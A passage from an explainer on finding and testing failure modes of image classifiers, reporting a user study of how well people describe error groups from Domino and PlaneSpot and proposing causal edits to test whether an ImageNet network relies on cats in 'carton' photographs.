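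The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, described a kind of image on which the network does badly. This produced 180 descriptions, three per group. The researchers then used CLIP to search for more images that matched each description, checked them by hand and measured the network's accuracy on them. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general.

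| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images matching the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino and PlaneSpot groups were equally coherent by the second measure, but their descriptions were correct at different rates. Across both methods, the number of matching images was almost uncorrelated with whether a description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two methods.

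The likely reason is that these methods select errors. If a network recognises 90% of zebras near people, a method can return only the 10% that the network misses. The group then looks coherent, and a reader concludes that the network generally fails on zebras near people.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and for 30% all three descriptions were different. The study was small, and specialists might agree more often about images from their own field, but the disagreement is a reason to ask several people and treat each distinct description as a separate hypothesis. Even a correct description in this study only shows which images the network does badly on, and further tests are needed to find out why.

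### Testing the cats in cartons

Dreyer and colleagues found photographs of cats in cartons in the ImageNet class "carton", but a causal test is still needed. The following steps would test whether the network relies on the cat in these photographs and on the carton in the rest of the class.

First, several people describe the group without seeing the heatmaps. If some answer "a living room" instead of "a cat", the researchers test the room separately as a second hypothesis. They then collect new photographs of cartons with and without cats. If the new photographs with cats don't fall in or near the group, the description doesn't capture what defines the group.

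Next come two edits. In one copy of each photograph, the researchers replace the cat with plain cardboard or background, and in another they replace the carton and leave the cat. Control copies have equally large edits elsewhere. ImageNet also has classes for cats, so removing the cat may raise the probability of "carton" simply by lowering a rival's score. The researchers should therefore compare the logit for "carton" and report the probability separately. Each combination of results has a different meaning:

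| | Removing the carton lowers the logit a lot | Removing the carton changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the cat lowers the logit a lot** | The network uses both cues | The group relies on the cat |
| **Removing the cat changes little** | The group relies on the carton | Either cue is enough, or a third feature is responsible |

Removing both the cat and the carton separates the two possibilities in the last cell. If the logit then falls sharply, either cue alone was enough. If it stays high, something else in the picture is responsible, such as the room. Removing the carton from photographs without cats should lower the logit a lot. If it doesn't, the rest of the class doesn't rely on the carton either, and the contrast between the two groups fails.

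The researchers then paste cats into photographs of baskets and other containers, with dogs of the same size as a control. If only the cats raise the "carton" logit, the effect is specific to cats. If the dogs raise it as much, the feature is more likely to be an animal in a container, or just the pasted edge. Pasting in a cushion would help to tell which. If neither animal raises it, the cat may raise the logit only when cardboard is also present.

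Real photographs of cats without cartons show whether the problem matters outside the class. If their "carton" logit is higher than in similar photographs of other animals, cats alone push the network towards the wrong answer. If the logits are the same, the cat is at most a supporting cue.

Finally, the researchers silence the direction that best separates the group from the rest of the class. If this lowers the logit for the cat photographs more than silencing random directions does, and hardly changes it for the others, they have found a place where a correction might work. If silencing the direction has no effect, even though removing the cat from the images did, the network carries the information along other directions, and the result of the image edit still stands.
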